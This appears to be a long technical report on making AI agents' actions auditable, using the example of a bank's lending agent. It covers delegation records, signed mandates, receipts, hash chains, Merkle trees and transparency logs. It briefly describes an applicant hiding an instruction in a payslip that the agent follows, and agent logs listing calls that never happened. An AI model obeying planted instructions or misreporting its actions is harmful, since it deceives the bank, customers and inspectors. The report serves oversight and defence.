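Some services don't use OAuth. When Kühlewind and Birkholz invited comments on their proposal, an engineer named Sweeney asked for guidance on chains in which one link uses cookies, API keys or custom session tokens. This could easily happen in the lending case, because the credit bureau may identify the bank only by a shared API key.

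Tools reached through MCP have a similar problem. According to Otsuka and colleagues, an agent that has logged in to an MCP server can generally use every tool on it, and its calls don't include a reference to the approval that justified them.

The IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* describes a working group formed to let automated clients prove to websites which company or product they belong to. Its charter covers sites meant for human readers and excludes both APIs and the identity of the person behind the agent, so the group's work would not help with the credit bureau.

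### Records from the user, the agent and the service

Even an unbroken chain is weak evidence if only the bank has a copy. The bank runs the authorisation server, so it could issue a new token with an old date. This is one reason to have the user's side, the agent and each service keep separate records, as Kühlewind and Birkholz propose. Their September 2026 draft defines four types of record:

| Record | What it captures | Example |
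|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Instructions, model responses, approvals and refusals | Ortiz assigns the application to the agent |
| Action | A call to a tool or service | The agent asks the bureau for the customer's debts |
| Delegation | Authority passing from one party to another, with its limits | The agent lets the letter service read one address |
| Authorisation transition | A change in what a party may do | Ortiz raises the agent's loan limit |

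Each record includes the run's shared identifier and a reference to the event that led to it, so the inspector can trace the refusal letter back to Ortiz's instruction.

The authorisation transition records show what the agent was allowed to do at a given moment. Suppose the agent could decide loans of up to $10,000 until Ortiz raised the limit to $25,000 at 10:05. The bank's current settings would suggest that the agent could refuse this $20,000 loan, but the records would show that it did so at 10:04, before it had that authority.

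#### Why the service's record is stronger

Under the draft, services are expected to record each request "as observed at the boundary, not as reported by the Agent". The agent's log can list a call to the bureau that never took place, but the bureau has no reason to record a request it didn't receive. The bank also can't edit the bureau's records.

A service-side record can reveal that a bank reran its agent until it got a better-looking trace. If each rerun queried the bureau again, the bureau would have a record of several requests, while the bank's file would show only one. The bank could avoid detection by saving the bureau's reply and reusing it in later runs.

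However, the bank itself keeps the application, lending policy, loan system and letter, so it also controls the service-side records for those steps. If the bank hired an outside firm to send its letters, the inspector would have a third independent source besides the credit bureau and the payroll service.

The draft is also unclear about who makes the action records. In one passage the agent makes them, while in another they are made where the call took effect, which for an outside call would be the service. A final standard would have to settle this, because an inspector should give much more weight to a record from the bureau than to one from the agent.

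#### What the design leaves unsolved

Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that their design does not solve collusion, uncooperative services or the alignment of the model behind the agent, meaning whether the model pursues the goals it should. A model that refused applicants for a bad reason could still leave complete and accurate records.

The design also creates a privacy problem. If the bank passes the whole chain to the bureau, the bureau learns Ortiz's identity, which programs handled the application, and roughly how large the bank's process is. A shared identifier would also let the bureau and the payroll service link their records about the customer. The draft suggests that the bank could replace the chain with a meaningless code before sending a request, and keep the record of what each code stands for. But the inspector would then have to ask the bank whom the code stood for, and check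 that the bank hadn't changed that record since.

### The AUDIT proposal

The draft has no official standing, because Kühlewind and Birkholz submitted it as individuals. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF in May for a session to form a working group on the subject. Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft supported the request. The group would have produced an architecture, common record formats, extensions to existing protocols, and deployment advice, and left auditing policies and compliance rules to others.

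The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July 2026 and did not form the group. The request's public history includes no reason. Overlap with other groups may have counted against it, as a reviewer, Thomas Fossati, had pointed out in May that the proposal overlapped with at least four. The proposed group would also have depended on their work. When Brooks (2026), in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, asked how agents would prove who they were, Kühlewind replied that the group would rely on identifiers developed elsewhere.

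One of those other groups is further along. At an IETF meeting in July 2026, an editor of its general architecture for program identities asked to start the group's final review of the document, which now covers delegation and impersonation. But this work doesn't give the bank and the bureau a common format for audit records, so for now they would have to agree on one themselves.

### Signed payment mandates

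Online shopping has the most developed system for proving what a person authorised an agent to do. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates, which are signed statements of what the agent may buy and how it may pay. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* covers purchases that the customer approves in person and purchases that the agent makes alone. Suppose a customer wants running shoes for under $120 from either of two shops and leaves the rest to an agent:

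1. A trusted screen shows the customer these limits. Ordinary code must run the screen, so that a language model can't misrepresent what the customer is signing.
2. The customer signs two "open" mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. Both contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
3. The agent finds a pair for $110, and the shop sends a signed description of the basket.
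4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for this basket. A hash ties them to the shop's description.
5. The shop checks the purchase against the customer's limits, and the company that holds the customer's card details checks the payment. If both accept, the payment goes through, and the agent receives signed receipts.

If the customer disputes the charge, an investigator can check the signatures, recompute the hashes and compare the basket with the limits. These checks can settle what the customer authorised, what the shop offered, and whether the purchase stayed within the limits. A customer who signed these limits could not plausibly deny authorising a $110 pair from one of the two shops, nor could a shop that charged $150 claim that the customer had agreed to it.

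The stored mandates must also remain checkable. A database may rearrange a document's fields when saving it, which would change the hash. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, an extension to a shopping protocol that works with AP2, therefore requires everyone to put the data into one standard form before signing or checking it. The bank could use the same method for its own records.

Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google and published it as open source, according to Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent*. Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for passkeys, explains that AP2 defines how people express their consent and Verifiable Intent defines how others can verify it. The shop and the card issuer can each see only the parts they need. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced in April that Google and Mastercard had contributed both systems to its standards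 work, in a group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa.

#### What mandates don't settle

AP2 is meant to supply evidence that helps payment networks decide who is liable. The specification doesn't cover how to resolve disputes, how long to keep the evidence, or how one shopping agent could pass its mandate to another.

A shop may accept a mandate signed by an approved agent provider instead of by the customer. If the customer later denies agreeing to the purchase, the main evidence comes from that provider, whose agent made the purchase.

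AP2 also forbids an agent from using one open mandate for several purchases. But this rule applies to the shopping agent, which the specification elsewhere treats as a possible attacker, so someone else has to enforce it. The company that holds the card details is the most natural choice because it sees every payment.

A similar mandate would work for the customer's consent to a credit check. The customer could sign a statement that lets this bank make one inquiry for this application before Friday, and the bureau could check the statement before replying. The loan decision itself is harder to cover, because ordinary code can compare a price with a limit but can't decide which of two conflicting income figures to believe.

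### Proof of Execution

A mandate works because the shop and the card company can refuse a purchase that breaks its terms. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, apply the same principle inside a firm's own systems. Their design divides the work among four components:

- The planner, which in the lending case is the AI model, proposes actions. The rest of the system doesn't trust it.
- The gateway compares each proposal with a contract, which lists what the agent may do, for whom and until when. It signs a decision to allow or deny the action.
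- The effector carries out allowed actions. It alone has the credentials to change anything.
- The recorder signs an entry for each event. The effector has to wait for this entry before it makes a change.

This removes the problem with Ortiz's login, because the model has no login of its own to misuse. If the model tried to approve a $200,000 mortgage, the gateway would deny the request, and the denial would be recorded.

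After a run, a checking program applies five tests:

1. The gateway approved the start of the run under a contract that was in force.
2. The gateway approved every action that had an effect, and the contract covered each one.
3. Nothing changed as a result of a request that the gateway had denied.
4. Nobody has altered the entries or their order.
5. The recorded inputs and settings match the hashes made at the time.

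If the run passes, the system issues a signed certificate.

#### What the proof assumes

Rhodes and Kang prove a limit on how often a bad run could pass. If the signatures and hashes are secure, the chance is at most

*negligible* + *ε*(missed action) + *ε*(undeclared input) + *ε*(clock error),

where each *ε* is the chance of a failure in the way the firm has set up the system. For example, if a forgotten administrator account can also enter refusals in the loan system, an action could bypass the recorder. Cryptography does nothing to reduce that chance, so the firm has to find and remove such accounts.

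The proof also assumes that nobody misuses the gateway's and recorder's keys. A bank that runs both components has those keys and could sign a false history, so the design protects the bank from its agent much better than it protects the inspector from the bank. For the inspector to rely on the proof, an outside party would have to run at least the recorder.

The system can also replay a run from its recorded inputs, but replay is proven to give the same result only when inference is deterministic.

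#### Measurements

Rhodes and Kang work at AlphaBitCore, the company behind the design, and tested a prototype on one desktop computer. Each time is the average of 1,000 trials:

| Task | Without the system | With it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | 4.1 ms | 6.8 ms | 65.9% |
| Five-step process | 18.4 ms | 20.9 ms | 13.6% |
| 50 actions in parallel | 61.2 ms | 63.9 ms | 4.4% |

The system added about 2.7 milliseconds each time, so the percentage slowdown depends mostly on how long the task took without it. A lending agent that spends several seconds waiting for its model would barely slow down. More complicated rules would take the gateway longer to check.

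A typical record of eight events takes up 1.1 KB after compression, or 110 MB for 100,000 loan decisions. These figures exclude saved tool responses and documents, which could take up ten to a hundred times as much space for an agent that reads long texts.

Rhodes and Kang also tried to fool the checker with actions that bypassed the gateway and with altered, reordered or deleted entries. They ran 10,000 trials of each type, and the checker rejected every attack and raised no false alarms. They acknowledge that this result follows from the design, since each attack broke one of the rules the checker tests. They did not try attacks with stolen keys, which are the ones a dishonest bank could carry out.

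### What the person meant

A valid chain shows that someone granted authority, but that authority may not match what the person wanted. Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The request passes through a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent. Good records could show which of the three agents went wrong. But if the user had signed a mandate for "a flight to Rome on Friday", the business-class ticket would satisfy it.

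Ortiz could have the same problem. Suppose Ortiz expected the agent to stop and ask whenever two income figures disagreed, but the grant said only to decide the application under the lending policy. The agent's refusal of the application would be within its authority, and every signature would be valid. Proof of Execution would also certify this run. Rhodes and Kang state that a contract that permits harmful actions will produce valid records of harm.

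The bank can turn some of these expectations into rules that a gateway can check, such as "do not refuse if two income figures differ by more than 10%". That rule would have stopped this refusal, because the figures were $5,200 and $3,900. But someone at the bank has to think of each rule in advance.

An attacker can also use the agent's authority. If the applicant hides an instruction in the payslip and the agent follows it, the agent still acts under its real identity, with a valid token from Ortiz. Security engineers call this a confused deputy. The narrow permissions limit the harm, but nothing in the chain shows that the instruction came from the applicant.

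#### What a click on "approve" proves

The bank could require Ortiz to approve each refusal. In one standard method, the authorisation server sends a request to Ortiz's phone and gives the agent a token only after Ortiz accepts. Otsuka and colleagues argue that this can't keep up with autonomous agents. If agents sent Ortiz 600 refusals in an eight-hour day, Ortiz would have 48 seconds for each one, even without breaks.

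The signed approval is good evidence that someone with access to Ortiz's phone accepted the request. It doesn't show that Ortiz thought about the request or had the information needed to judge it. If the screen showed "Refuse: payments would be 47% of income", Ortiz would have had no reason to suspect that the payslip gave a higher income. The bank should record exactly what the screen showed and include a hash of that record in what Ortiz signs.

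The bank could also record which documents Ortiz opened and how long the decision took. An approval after two seconds suggests that Ortiz didn't read the file, but Ortiz could also leave a file open for two minutes without reading it. A better test would be to slip some applications with deliberate errors into the queue, before any letters go out, and count how many Ortiz catches. If Ortiz caught 19 out of 20, the inspector would have reason to take the approvals seriously, though Ortiz might still have approved this customer's refusal without checking it.

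## Keeping a log that cannot be altered or cut without detection

The bank's file on the refused loan could now hold signed tool responses, evidence of which software ran, and tokens that trace the agent's authority back to Ortiz. But the bank keeps the file, so it can delete a payroll response along with its signature, and the inspector will find nothing wrong with the documents that remain. Engineers therefore protect the log itself in stages, because each technique stops one kind of tampering and leaves another possible.

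### A signed receipt for each call

The simplest protection is a receipt, a signed record that one tool call took place. Gupta (2025), in *Verifiability-First Agents*, defines a receipt as

*R* = ⟨id, tool, args_hash, result_hash, *t*, *σ*⟩.

The receipt for the payroll lookup contains an identifier for the call, the name of the payroll service, a hash of the request, a hash of the reply, the time, and a signature. A wrapper between the agent and its tools hashes the request, passes it on, hashes the reply, and sends the hashes to a separate program for signing. The agent doesn't have the signing key, so it can't make a receipt for a payroll lookup it never ran. Since the receipt contains only a hash of the reply, the bank also has to keep the reply itself.

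Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, proposes a receipt made earlier, when a program that enforces the bank's rules decides whether the agent may use a tool. The receipt records the tool, the decision, the time and the signer, and can include a hash of the rules in force. If the bank publishes its rules, the inspector can recompute the hash to see which version applied. An "allow" receipt for the refusal letter shows that the agent had permission to send it, but not that the letter went out. Farley warns that receipt formats often don't distinguish permission from completion, and recommends a second receipt after the call returns.

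*An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026) distinguishes, within a single record, between an action the agent has sent and a result someone has observed. It also requires a record of every refusal, error and timeout. Without these records, a bank couldn't show that its controls had ever stopped anything.

The inspector has to get the signer's public key from somewhere other than the receipt, because a forger could sign a false receipt with a new key and include the matching public key. Farley's draft has banned relying on the receipt's copy of the key since a public test of an earlier version exposed this weakness. The draft also guards against faked supporting evidence. A receipt can cite a statement signed by another source, such as the payroll service, but the bank could sign such a statement itself with a second key. The inspector should therefore count the statement as independent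 only if the key belongs to someone the bank doesn't control.

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) describes a format that puts a whole session into one signed document. It lists the messages, tool calls, tool results, system events and, where available, the model's reasoning. An inspector could read the lending agent's run from start to finish, which is much easier than working from hashes. But the whole session can be signed only after it ends, so the bank has time to edit the document first. The format also makes some important fields optional, including the time of each entry and the identifier that links a call to its result. An attached summary gives the session's start and end times, but the signature doesn't cover it, so the inspector should use the times in the record itself. The bank could reasonably use receipts as evidence and the session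 document for reading.

None of these signatures reveals a missing receipt. Nothing in the formula connects one receipt to the next, although Gupta compares the log to an uneditable diary. If the bank deletes the payroll receipt, all the others still pass verification.

### Linking the records in a chain

A hash chain connects the records by including a hash from each one in the next. Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, uses this formula:

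```
chain_hash = SHA-256(content_hash || prev_chain_hash || timestamp || agent_id)
```

The double bars mean the pieces are joined end to end. The content hash is a hash of the record itself, and the previous chain hash comes from the record before it. For the first record, the previous chain hash is 32 zero bytes.

The draft also specifies the length of each piece, because otherwise "ab" followed by "c" would give the same hash as "a" followed by "bc". The two hashes take 32 bytes each and the time takes 8. The agent's name comes last, after a 4-byte number that gives its length.

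The table shows three records from the lending run, with invented hashes shortened to four characters. In the third row, the bank has changed the customer's debt payments from $1,400 to $1,700 so that the refusal would look justified even with the income shown on the payslip.

| Record | Content hash | Previous chain hash | Chain hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Payslip: $5,200 | a3f1 | 0000 | 5be2 |
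| 2. Credit bureau: $1,400 | 77c0 | 5be2 | c914 |
| 2. Altered: $1,700 | 19d4 | 5be2 | 8e07 |
| 3. Payroll service: $3,900 | e06d | c914 | 2f8a |

The altered record has the chain hash 8e07, but record 3 still contains c914, so the inspector can see that someone has changed record 2. Deleting record 2 would also break the chain, because record 3 would then follow a record whose chain hash is 5be2.

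Under Emirdag's draft, the inspector checks that each record's content hash matches the record, its chain hash matches the formula, its signature is valid, and its sequence number is one higher than the previous record's. Checking the links requires only the hashes, times and agent's name, so someone can do it without seeing the customer's data.

Each receipt in Farley's chain instead contains a hash of the whole previous receipt, including its signature. If the bank re-signed an old receipt with a new key, the next link would break even though the receipt's content hadn't changed.

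### Lodging the latest value outside the bank

The bank has the signing key and runs the logging software, so it can alter record 2, then recompute and re-sign every record after it. The new chain would pass all four checks. If the agent makes 100,000 loan decisions a year with six records each, the bank would have to redo up to 600,000 records for a year's log, which a computer could do in minutes.

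To prevent this, the bank must give the latest chain hash to an outsider before the bank has a reason to change anything. Each chain hash depends on all the earlier records, so a single 32-byte hash is enough to commit the bank to the whole history. If the bank had given the outsider 2f8a and later rewrote record 2, its chain would no longer produce 2f8a.

The bank can still rewrite anything it has recorded since it last lodged a hash. It has almost 14 hours to rewrite the refusal from 10:04 if it lodges a hash every midnight, but at most a minute if it lodges one every minute. Either schedule would expose a bank that began falsifying its file only when the inspector announced a visit, as KPMG's staff did with their audit papers.

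Farley points out that the lodged hash gives little protection if whoever deletes the records can delete it too. It could be lodged with Rekor, a public log for software signatures from the Linux Foundation's Sigstore project. Farley describes a working prototype that submits receipts to Rekor, which returns signed evidence that each receipt existed at that time. The hash could also be lodged with the other party to each call. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest that agents could send their records to each other over the connection they already have open. If the credit bureau used an agent to answer requests, it would then hold copies that the bank couldn't edit.

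### Proving one record among a million

If the bank's chain has grown to 1,048,576 records and the inspector wants to check the first one against the latest lodged hash, the bank would have to supply a content hash and a time for every record in between, because the two are connected only through those records. At 40 bytes per record, that comes to about 42 MB.

A Merkle tree needs only 640 bytes. It combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash remains, called the root. With four records, it looks like this:

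```
                     root
                   /      \
                AB          CD
               /  \        /  \
              A    B      C    D
              |    |      |    |
Record:       1    2      3    4
```

*A*, *B*, *C* and *D* are the hashes of the four records. *AB* is the hash of *A* and *B* together, and the root is the hash of *AB* and *CD* together.

To prove that record 3 is in the tree, the bank gives the inspector the record and two hashes, *D* and *AB*. The inspector hashes the record to get *C*, combines *C* with *D* to get *CD*, and combines *AB* with *CD* to get the root. If this matches the lodged root, record 3 was in the log when the bank lodged the root. The inspector doesn't need to see the other three records.

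The proof contains one hash for each level of the tree. Doubling the number of records adds one level, so a tree of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records has 20 levels, and the proof contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

Farley's draft uses a Merkle tree to reveal selected fields of a receipt, and it follows the same rules as the public logs of website certificates. A checking program puts a 0 byte in front of each record before hashing it, and a 1 byte in front of each pair of hashes before combining them. Without these bytes, a forger could present two joined hashes as if they were a record. The program also has to handle trees whose size isn't a power of two. With five records, the first four form one branch and the fifth forms the other, so the proof for the fifth contains only one hash. Some programs fill the tree with blanks up to eight places and require three hashes, so they would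 reject a valid proof.

A Merkle tree also lets an outsider check, through a consistency proof, that records have only been added to a log. Suppose the regulator has kept *AB*, the root from when the log had two records. The log keeper now supplies *CD* and the new root. If *AB* and *CD* combine to give the new root, the first two records are still there and unchanged.

Emirdag's draft uses the chain alone, and Emirdag writes that this gives "the same structural guarantee" as a Merkle proof. That is true if the inspector trusts the log keeper's signature on the record's position. An inspector who wants to check the position against a later hash still needs every link between the record and that hash. Emirdag plans to align the format with the standard proofs in a later version.

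### Transparency services and witnesses

In the methods described so far, the outsider holds only a hash. A transparency service holds the log itself, separately from the operator, and never removes or reorders entries. The IETF's framework for such services is SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), and RFC 9943 describes its architecture. It was first used for software, where a buyer may want to know who signed each component of a program.

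A bank that used such a service would sign a record and submit it. The service would check the record against its entry rules, add it to the log and return a log receipt. The receipt contains the service's signature and a proof, usually from a Merkle tree, that the record is in the log. The inspector can check the receipt years later with the service's public key, without contacting the bank.

The bank doesn't have to hand over customers' data. According to slides from a July meeting published by the IETF (2026), another new standard, RFC 9995, lets a signer sign a hash and keep the document elsewhere. But the bank should add random data to a short value before hashing it, because if it submitted the hash of "$3,900" alone, the service could find the figure by hashing every likely salary.

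In Emirdag's version, the service rejects a record if its sequence number or previous chain hash doesn't follow from the last one, which stops the bank from replacing an old record. The service must also have no financial or operational interest in what the agent does, but this leaves open who pays the service. If the bank does, the service has a reason to keep the bank happy, as accounting firms do with the companies they audit. Emirdag's company, VERIDIC, has an interest in this market. *Evidence Envelope Specification v0.1* (Emirdag, 2026) is open for anyone to use, but VERIDIC keeps its log-keeping infrastructure proprietary.

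#### Showing different logs to different people

A dishonest service could keep two logs. It could show the inspector one in which the agent queried the payroll service once, and show the customer's lawyer another with two queries. Each log would have correct hashes and valid signatures, so neither reader could detect the problem alone.

Emirdag's draft describes SCITT as a guarantee against showing different readers different histories, but it also assumes that the service is honest. Farley more cautiously states that receipts and chains can't show whether everyone saw the same history. To check this, readers have to compare what they were shown or rely on a log with witnesses.

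A witness is an independent party that stores the last root it saw. When the service publishes a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs the root only if the proof shows that the new log extends the old one. If it has signed a root for the log with one payroll query, it won't sign a conflicting root for the log with two queries.

Suppose there are *n* witnesses and the inspector accepts a root only if *k* of them have signed it. Two conflicting roots need 2*k* signatures in total. An honest witness signs at most one of them, so the service needs at least 2*k* − *n* dishonest witnesses to get both accepted. With five witnesses and four required signatures, it would need three. If the inspector required only three signatures, one dishonest witness would be enough. Requiring all five would be safest, but one offline witness could then hold up the log.

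### Events that never reach the log

All of these techniques protect only records that exist. Suppose the lending agent queried the payroll service twice and got $5,200, then $3,900, and the bank wants to get rid of the first reply, which matches the payslip.

Emirdag's draft lists the suppression of evidence among the threats it addresses. It says that a gap in the sequence numbers, or an odd time, is evidence of suppression even if an attacker controls the software that captures the records. Whether there is a gap depends on when the bank drops the reply:

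| What the bank does | What the inspector can find |
|---|---|
| Deletes the record after registering it | The service still has it |
| Deletes the record after numbering it but before registering it | A gap, unless the bank gives the number to the next record |
| Stops the software from capturing the call | No gap |
| Omits the call from the list of tool calls in the refusal's record | No gap, because entries in that list have no sequence numbers |
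| Files the call under another agent's name and doesn't mention that chain | No gap in the chain it shows |

The claim is therefore true only for a limited attacker, such as an intruder who can delete records from a queue but can't renumber the rest. An attacker who controls the capturing software can drop an event before it gets a number. The draft recommends keeping the signing key in separate protected hardware, but that hardware can sign only what it receives. In one of the two arrangements the draft allows, the transparency service numbers records when they arrive, so a record the bank never submits can't leave a gap.

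Timestamps don't help much either. An agent pauses irregularly while it waits for its model and for outside services, so a gap of a few seconds between two records is weak evidence that a record was removed.

#### Choosing the capture points

The bank can make omissions harder by choosing carefully where it records events. If the harness records each request before sending it and each reply when it arrives, a lost reply leaves an unanswered request in the log. The bank could also send all outgoing traffic through one gateway, preferably run by a different team, that keeps its own records. An inspector could then compare the gateway's records with the harness's.

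The harness itself can run as attested software. The inspector, or an expert the inspector trusts, can read its code and confirm that it records every reply before passing it to the model. Ghanem and Al-Bander give this arrangement their highest grade. But it covers only calls that go through the harness, so the bank also has to show that no other program could call the payroll service with its credentials.

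The best check on outside calls is to compare the log with the outside services' own records, which would show both queries to the payroll service. The comparison should start from those records, because starting from the bank's log would miss any call left out of it. Some mismatches will have harmless causes. For example, if the connection fails after the payroll service has replied, the service will have a record of a reply the agent never received.

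#### Cutting off the end

The bank could also hand over a chain with its last records missing. Suppose a second agent reviewed the refusal an hour later and recorded that the first had ignored the payslip. If that is the last record in the chain, the bank can delete it without breaking any link. The remaining records pass all four of Emirdag's checks, because they don't include the chain's expected length.

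Farley considers this omission the one most worth guarding against, because the record an operator most wants to hide is often the latest. To make it detectable, the bank regularly lodges a signed statement of the number of records and the last hash outside the bank. If the bank lodged a count of 5,013 and hands over 5,012 records, the inspector knows that one is missing. Farley says that a checker without such a statement should report only that the records are intact, never that they are complete. Toraman (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, proposes registering chained receipts with a transparency service, partly to detect records missing from the end.

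Any record newer than the last lodged count is still at risk. The bank can shorten the period of risk by submitting an entry every minute, even if the entry only states that nothing has happened. A ten-minute gap would then need an explanation. The inspector also needs a full list of the bank's chains, because the count for one chain doesn't show whether the bank has others it hasn't disclosed.

### Stolen keys

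A thief who copies the bank's signing key can make records that look genuine. Farley notes that all receipts signed with a compromised key become suspect. If an inspector found an embarrassing record, a dishonest bank could then claim that a thief had made it.

Registering records with an outside transparency service limits the damage from a stolen key. If the service registered a record in March and the thief got the key in June, the theft doesn't cast doubt on the record. But it is hard to establish when the theft happened, because a theft can go unnoticed at first, as the flaw in Nikon's camera did.

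Emirdag's draft requires banks to keep signing keys in tamper-resistant hardware and replace them at least once a year. The hardware makes a key hard to copy, but an intruder who controls the program that sends records for signing doesn't need a copy, because the hardware will sign false records too. With yearly replacement, a thief could also use a stolen key for up to a year unless the bank noticed the theft.

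### Wrong clocks

The order of two events can decide whether an action was lawful. In the earlier example, the records showed the agent refusing the loan at 10:04, a minute before Ortiz gave it the authority. But if the agent's clock was two minutes slow, the agent refused the loan at 10:06, when it already had the authority.

The links within a chain establish the order of its records even if the clocks are wrong. To order records in different chains, the bank can use hashes instead of times. If the refusal's record contains the hash of the record in which Ortiz raised the limit, the refusal's record must be the later one, because nobody could have known that hash before the limit change was recorded.

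The log can also help establish when the bank made a record. A log receipt shows that the record existed by the time the service registered it. If the record contains the service's latest root, the bank must have made the record after the service published that root. If the service publishes a new root every minute and registers records promptly, the inspector can date the record to within a minute or two.

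Emirdag's rules on time are looser. The bank must submit a record within 300 seconds of capturing it, so it can't submit one today with last month's capture time. The recorded time of the action can't be later than the capture time, but it can be any amount earlier, so the bank could capture a record today of a payroll check that it says took place in June. An inspector should look for records in which the two times are far apart. The 300-second rule can also exclude honest records. If the bank lost its internet connection for ten minutes, the service would have to reject the records captured in the first five.

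### When the bank and the log keeper collude

If the bank and the transparency service work together, they can invent, alter or remove records, and anyone who relies only on that service's receipts won't notice. Emirdag acknowledges this as a basic limit of any system with two parties. If the bank runs the service itself, the draft treats the protection against tampering as void.

Like witnesses, a second service makes collusion harder. At the IETF's July meeting, Mih reported that one signed statement had been registered with two independent services, one of them built on Microsoft's software, and that both log receipts had passed independent checks. A regulator could require banks to register each record with two companies that the regulator chooses, so that a bank would have to corrupt both.

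The bank could also include the log receipt, or a link to it, in the refusal letter. The customer would then have evidence that the record existed, and the bank and the service couldn't remove the record later without contradicting a document the customer holds.

Like WORM storage, these measures protect a record only once it is in the log, so they would preserve a payroll figure that the bank had falsified before logging it.

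### Speed and cost

Gupta tested a system that makes signed receipts and has small AI models check them for suspicious behaviour. Over 150 test runs, with agents built on models of 7 to 13 billion weights, the system added less than 6.5% to the running time, or a few milliseconds per action. This includes more than the receipts, which should add less on their own. The figure is only a rough guide, because the paper is inconsistent elsewhere. For example, its text gives a false-alarm rate below 7%, while its table gives 9%. But a few milliseconds agrees with the 2.7 milliseconds that Rhodes and Kang measured for their gateway and recorder.

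Neither Emirdag nor Farley reports how long it takes to register a record with an outside service. The agent need not wait for the log receipt if the bank accepts that it could still alter the record until registration.

A more basic limit of a chain is that the bank can't finish two records at once, because each record needs the chain hash of the one before. If each record takes 5 milliseconds, one chain can hold at most 200 records a second. If the transparency service assigns the numbers and each exchange with it takes 50 milliseconds, the limit is 20 a second. At six records per loan, that still allows 12,000 loans an hour, which is plenty for the lending agent. A payments company with 1,000 actions a second would need at least five chains at 200 records a second each, or at least 50 chains at 20 records a second each.

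Emirdag's draft gives each agent its own chain but identifies the agent by its deployment. If the bank runs 200 copies of the lending agent as one deployment, all 200 must take turns adding entries to the same chain. The bank could give each copy its own name and chain, but then the chains would no longer establish the order of events across copies, and the inspector would have to check the ends of 200 chains.

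Merkle trees avoid most of the queue because a service can collect the hashes that arrive in one second, in any order, and publish one root for all of them. The IETF slides also describe a variant, the Merkle Mountain Range, which lets several computers add records without coordinating with each other. The bank could combine the two methods by keeping a short chain for each loan and submitting the last hash of each chain to the tree.

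### Which of these are standards

Most of the IETF's general specifications for transparency services are now official, but every format for agents' records is still an individual Internet-Draft, a working proposal that no IETF group has adopted. Anyone can post an Internet-Draft, and it expires after six months unless a new version replaces it.

| Document | What it covers | Standing |
|---|---|---|
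| RFC 9943 | How transparency services work | Published |
| RFC 9942 | Log receipts | Published in June 2026 |
| RFC 9995 | Signing a hash in place of a document | Published in July 2026 |
| SCRAPI | How to submit records to a service | Approved; awaiting publication in July 2026 |
| Birkholz and colleagues | A whole agent session | Individual draft; second version posted |
| Emirdag | One significant action, in a chain | Individual draft; expiry date of 15 October 2026 has passed |
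| Farley | Permission decisions | Individual draft; expires 2 March 2027 |
| Mih | Actions, refusals and errors | Individual draft; new version in November 2026 |
| Toraman | Receipts in a chain | Individual draft; expires 25 December 2026 |

Emirdag does not appear to have posted a replacement. Emirdag's draft makes the common mistake of describing Article 12 of the EU AI Act as a rule on tamper-resistant logging. Gupta's design comes from a research paper and was never proposed as a standard.

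Until the formats converge, an inspector may need a different program to check each bank's records. Before the July meeting, seven teams tested whether their systems could check each other's records. Each had its own way of turning a record into the exact bytes to hash. One team found that its results depended on whether a program hashed an identifier's raw bytes or its text form.

Mih proposed that the SCITT group adopt one common method for this step and leave the content of agents' records to others. Mih expected the auditing group that Kühlewind had proposed to handle that content, but earlier that month the IETF had declined a request for a session on forming it. The SCITT group was itself discussing whether to close, take on new work, or only keep a list of formats that other groups define.

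## Showing which inputs led to a decision

Suppose the bank's log is complete and nobody has altered it. The inspector can see that the agent read four documents before it refused the loan: the payslip, the credit bureau's reply, the payroll service's reply and the lending policy. The log doesn't show which of them led to the refusal. The agent may have refused because payments would be 47% of the income reported by the payroll service, because the two income figures differed, or because of something irrelevant, such as the employer's address.

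An input is part of a decision's lineage if it was in the model's context when the model made the decision. It influenced the decision if removing it would have changed the decision or made it less likely. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, also distinguishes support, which is whether the input justifies the decision. An input can influence a decision without supporting it, as when a false entry in an agent's memory causes an action that nothing justifies. The payroll figure, by contrast, supports a refusal under the bank's 40% rule even if the agent ignored it.

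These relations also need different kinds of evidence. The harness can log which documents went into a model call, but influence has to be inferred, for instance by removing a document and running the agent again. If the agent itself states what it relied on, Wang and colleagues call the link "declared" and treat it as the weakest kind.

### Drawing the run as a graph

Lineage is easiest to follow as a graph. The usual vocabulary is PROV, a 2013 standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). It has three basic classes: entities (data), activities (things that happened) and agents (the people, organisations or programs responsible). Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, added types for AI agents, prompts, model calls and tool calls. The refusal would look roughly like this:

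```
payslip ($5,200) --------+
bureau reply ($1,400) ---+
payroll reply ($3,900) --+--> prompt --> model call --> decision --> loan system
lending policy (40%) ----+                   |

lending agent
                                     (acting for Ortiz)
```

The arrows here follow the data, while PROV's own arrows point from a result back to its source. In PROV's terms, the model call "used" the prompt, and the decision "was generated by" the model call and "was attributed to" the lending agent. A developer marks each tool with one line of code and wraps the model in a small recording program, which builds the graph as the agent runs. Souza and colleagues illustrate the method with a metal 3D printing project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The agent's decision about one layer affects its decision about the next, so one mistake can spread through thousands of layers.

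If the credit bureau discovered that it had reported car loans that 300 people had already paid off, the bank could follow the graph forwards from those replies to find and reconsider every refusal that had one in its lineage. The inspector can follow the graph backwards from the refusal to all four documents. But the graph can't show which document mattered, because all four enter the model in a single prompt and a single arrow leads from the model call to the decision.

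### Labels that travel with the data

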